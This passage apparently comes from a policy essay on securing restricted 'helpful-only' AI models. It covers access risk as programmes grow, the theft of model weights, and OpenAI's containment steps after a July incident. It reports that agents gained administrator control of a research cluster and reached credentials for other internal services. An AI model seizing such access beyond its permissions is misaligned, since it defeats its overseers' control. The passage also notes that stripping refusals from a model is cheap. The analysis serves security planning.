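A larger programme has more points where someone could gain unauthorised access. If each organisation with access had a 1% chance of a serious lapse in a year (an invented rate), the chance of at least one lapse would be about 39% among 50 organisations and 87% among 200. Project Glasswing grew from roughly 50 organisations to roughly 200 in a few months. The known failure came through a supplier, not a partner, but it is hard to avoid risk rising as a programme grows. Limiting the number of users in each organisation and requiring them to log in with a physical key both help. OpenAI writes on its application form for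 organisations that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights of a helpful-only model would do more damage than misusing an account, because the developer could not recall stolen weights, just as it could not recall a published model.

AI companies disclose little about how they guard against this. The most specific account concerns OpenAI's handling of the research model after the July incident. The company moved the saved versions into restricted storage, deleted the copies it could find in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version, so it evidently had not known about every version in use. OpenAI has since promised tighter control of its weights in general.

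The incident gave reason to worry about theft of model weights as well as escape. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached credentials for other internal services. OpenAI doesn't report that they took any weights, but an outside attacker with similar abilities might have tried to steal them.

Extra protection for the helpful-only copies alone would not be enough, because removing refusals from an ordinary model costs little. A thief who stole the weights of a leading model's public version could soon have something close to the helpful-only one. A company that wants to keep such a model from criminals has to protect every copy of its strongest weights, including the ones its own researchers are testing.
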